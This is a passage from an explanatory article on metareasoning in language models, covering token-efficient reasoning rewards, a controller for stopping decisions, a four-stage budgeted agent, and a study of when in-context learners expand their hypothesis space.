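The researchers trained the controller by comparing several attempts at each problem. Every correct attempt earned a reward, plus a bonus that depended on how short it was compared with the other correct attempts. If the correct attempts took 2,000, 3,000 and 6,000 tokens, the first would receive the full bonus, the second three quarters of it and the third none. Across seven tests, the controller raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model by 4.7 points and cut its output by 53 per cent. With a Qwen3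 model not used in the controller's training, accuracy rose by 2.9 points and output fell by half. The output figures count the reasoning model's tokens but not the controller's computation.

Neither the three modes nor the controller rewards the model for giving up early on a problem it can't solve, because each method penalizes a long wrong answer no more than a short one. Such problems took up about a third of the tokens in the exams of Fan and colleagues.

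Dahal and colleagues gave an agent a fuller metareasoning step, in which a controller directs workers that are themselves language models or coding agents. The controller repeatedly updates a short summary of what the run has established, proposes tasks, judges which is worth doing given the remaining budget, and sends the chosen task to workers with the relevant earlier results. It isn't given the remaining budget when proposing tasks, so that it also considers ones that would use a lot of it. Its own calls count towards the same limit as the workers' calls.

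They compared this agent with one that had the same workers but chose each action in a single step, after reading the whole history of the run. They tested both agents with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on four sets of tasks. With the largest budgets, the four-stage agent scored higher in all 12 comparisons, by about 4 points on average. When it rebuilt programs with GPT-5.5, it passed 71.5 per cent of the tests, compared with 63.7 for the single-step agent and 58.0 for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

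With a limit of 400 calls, however, the four-stage agent using Opus 4.8 scored 56.6 per cent, against 62.7 for the simpler one. At 1,200 calls the four-stage agent led by only 67.2 to 65.3. This is the metareasoning-partition problem again, because calls used for control leave fewer for the work. Somebody therefore has to predict whether a run will be long enough to justify the extra stages. The two agents also stored their history differently, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from judging the options.

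### Who supplies the price and the estimate

The remedies differ less in who sets the price than in where the estimate of the benefit comes from.

| Remedy | Price of reasoning | Estimate of its benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Charge per token | Researchers set it at 0.1 | In training, the model's probability for an answer the researchers supplied; afterwards, the habits this produced |
| Three modes | Researchers chose the rewards and token limits | The model's habits from mathematics problems with known answers |
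| Controller at paragraph breaks | Researchers chose the bonus for shorter correct answers | The controller's habits from problems with known answers |
| Four-stage agent | Researchers set the limit on calls | The model's own judgement of each option, when prompted |

The first three methods train a model to judge when to stop reasoning on familiar kinds of task. This training transfers to new problems to the extent that they resemble the old ones, and it can also transfer to a different reasoning model. But judging when to stop is more a specific skill than a sign of general intelligence. When Wen and colleagues used the much larger DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the controller, without this training, accuracy was 7.6 points lower than with their own 4-billion-parameter controller.

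The four-stage agent comes closer to judging the worth of inquiry on a new task, because it has to assess options that its developers never saw. But researchers can't tell from its final scores whether those assessments were accurate. To check them, researchers need a task in which they can calculate what an inquiry is worth.

### Paying to consider more hypotheses

In *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) built such a task. A learner predicts whether each of 16 numbered positions has the label 0 or 1. At first it considers only rules in which the labels change from 0 to 1 at some position. By accepting a penalty, it can also consider rules in which they change back to 0 at a higher position. Thinking longer about the original rules would never produce one of the new ones, so deciding whether to add them is different from deciding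 how long to reason.

Labels that don't fit may be random errors, a lasting exception at one position, a shift in the original rule, or a sign of the larger set. The learner can pay to expand, pay less to record an exception, wait for another label or carry on as before. The gain from expanding now, compared with never doing so, is roughly

H × [pΔ − (1 − p)δ] − c

where H is the number of rounds left, p is the probability that the larger set is needed, and c is the price. Δ is the loss per round from not having the larger set when it is needed, and δ is the loss per round from having it when it isn't.

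Suppose p is 0.7, Δ is 0.5 and δ is 0.1. Expanding is worth 0.32 per round before subtracting the price. At a price of 4, expanding gains 5.6 with 30 rounds left and loses 2.4 with five left. The evidence is the same in both cases, so a rule based only on the evidence must give the wrong answer in one of them.

Li and colleagues trained small networks on this task, rewarding good predictions and penalizing expansion. The networks came close to the policy the researchers had calculated, and responded to the size of the penalty and the number of rounds left in nearly the right proportions. Like the trained controllers, they had learned to judge the value of inquiry in one familiar setting.

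The researchers then tested 13 versions of open language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, none of them trained on the task. When these models answered without reasoning, they made almost the same decision whatever labels they had seen, even though the labels affected their predictions. In more than half of the situations where expanding was right, the models' predictions had moved towards those of the larger set, but ten of the 13 never chose to expand in those situations.

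Next, the researchers told the models how much expanding would gain per round. Eleven models became more likely to expand as the gain rose, but largely ignored the price and the number of rounds left. When three models could reason first, they weighed all three quantities in roughly the right proportions. But when these three had to work from the labels alone, only Qwen3 8B finished reasoning within the token limit, and it still failed to estimate the gain.

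Reasoning therefore helped these models use a forecast of what inquiry would achieve, but it did not help them make one, which is the harder part of the circularity problem. Even this task was easier than the one a factory faces when it may have overlooked a possibility, because the researchers had already defined the larger set of rules.

The models were also small. A model with 32 billion parameters did no better from the labels alone, at least without reasoning, but the study tested no model as capable as GPT-5.5. Researchers could test such a model's judgement by having the four-stage agent forecast the gain from each option, then running some of the options it rejected as well as those it chose. If they ran only the chosen options, they would miss good ones it had undervalued.
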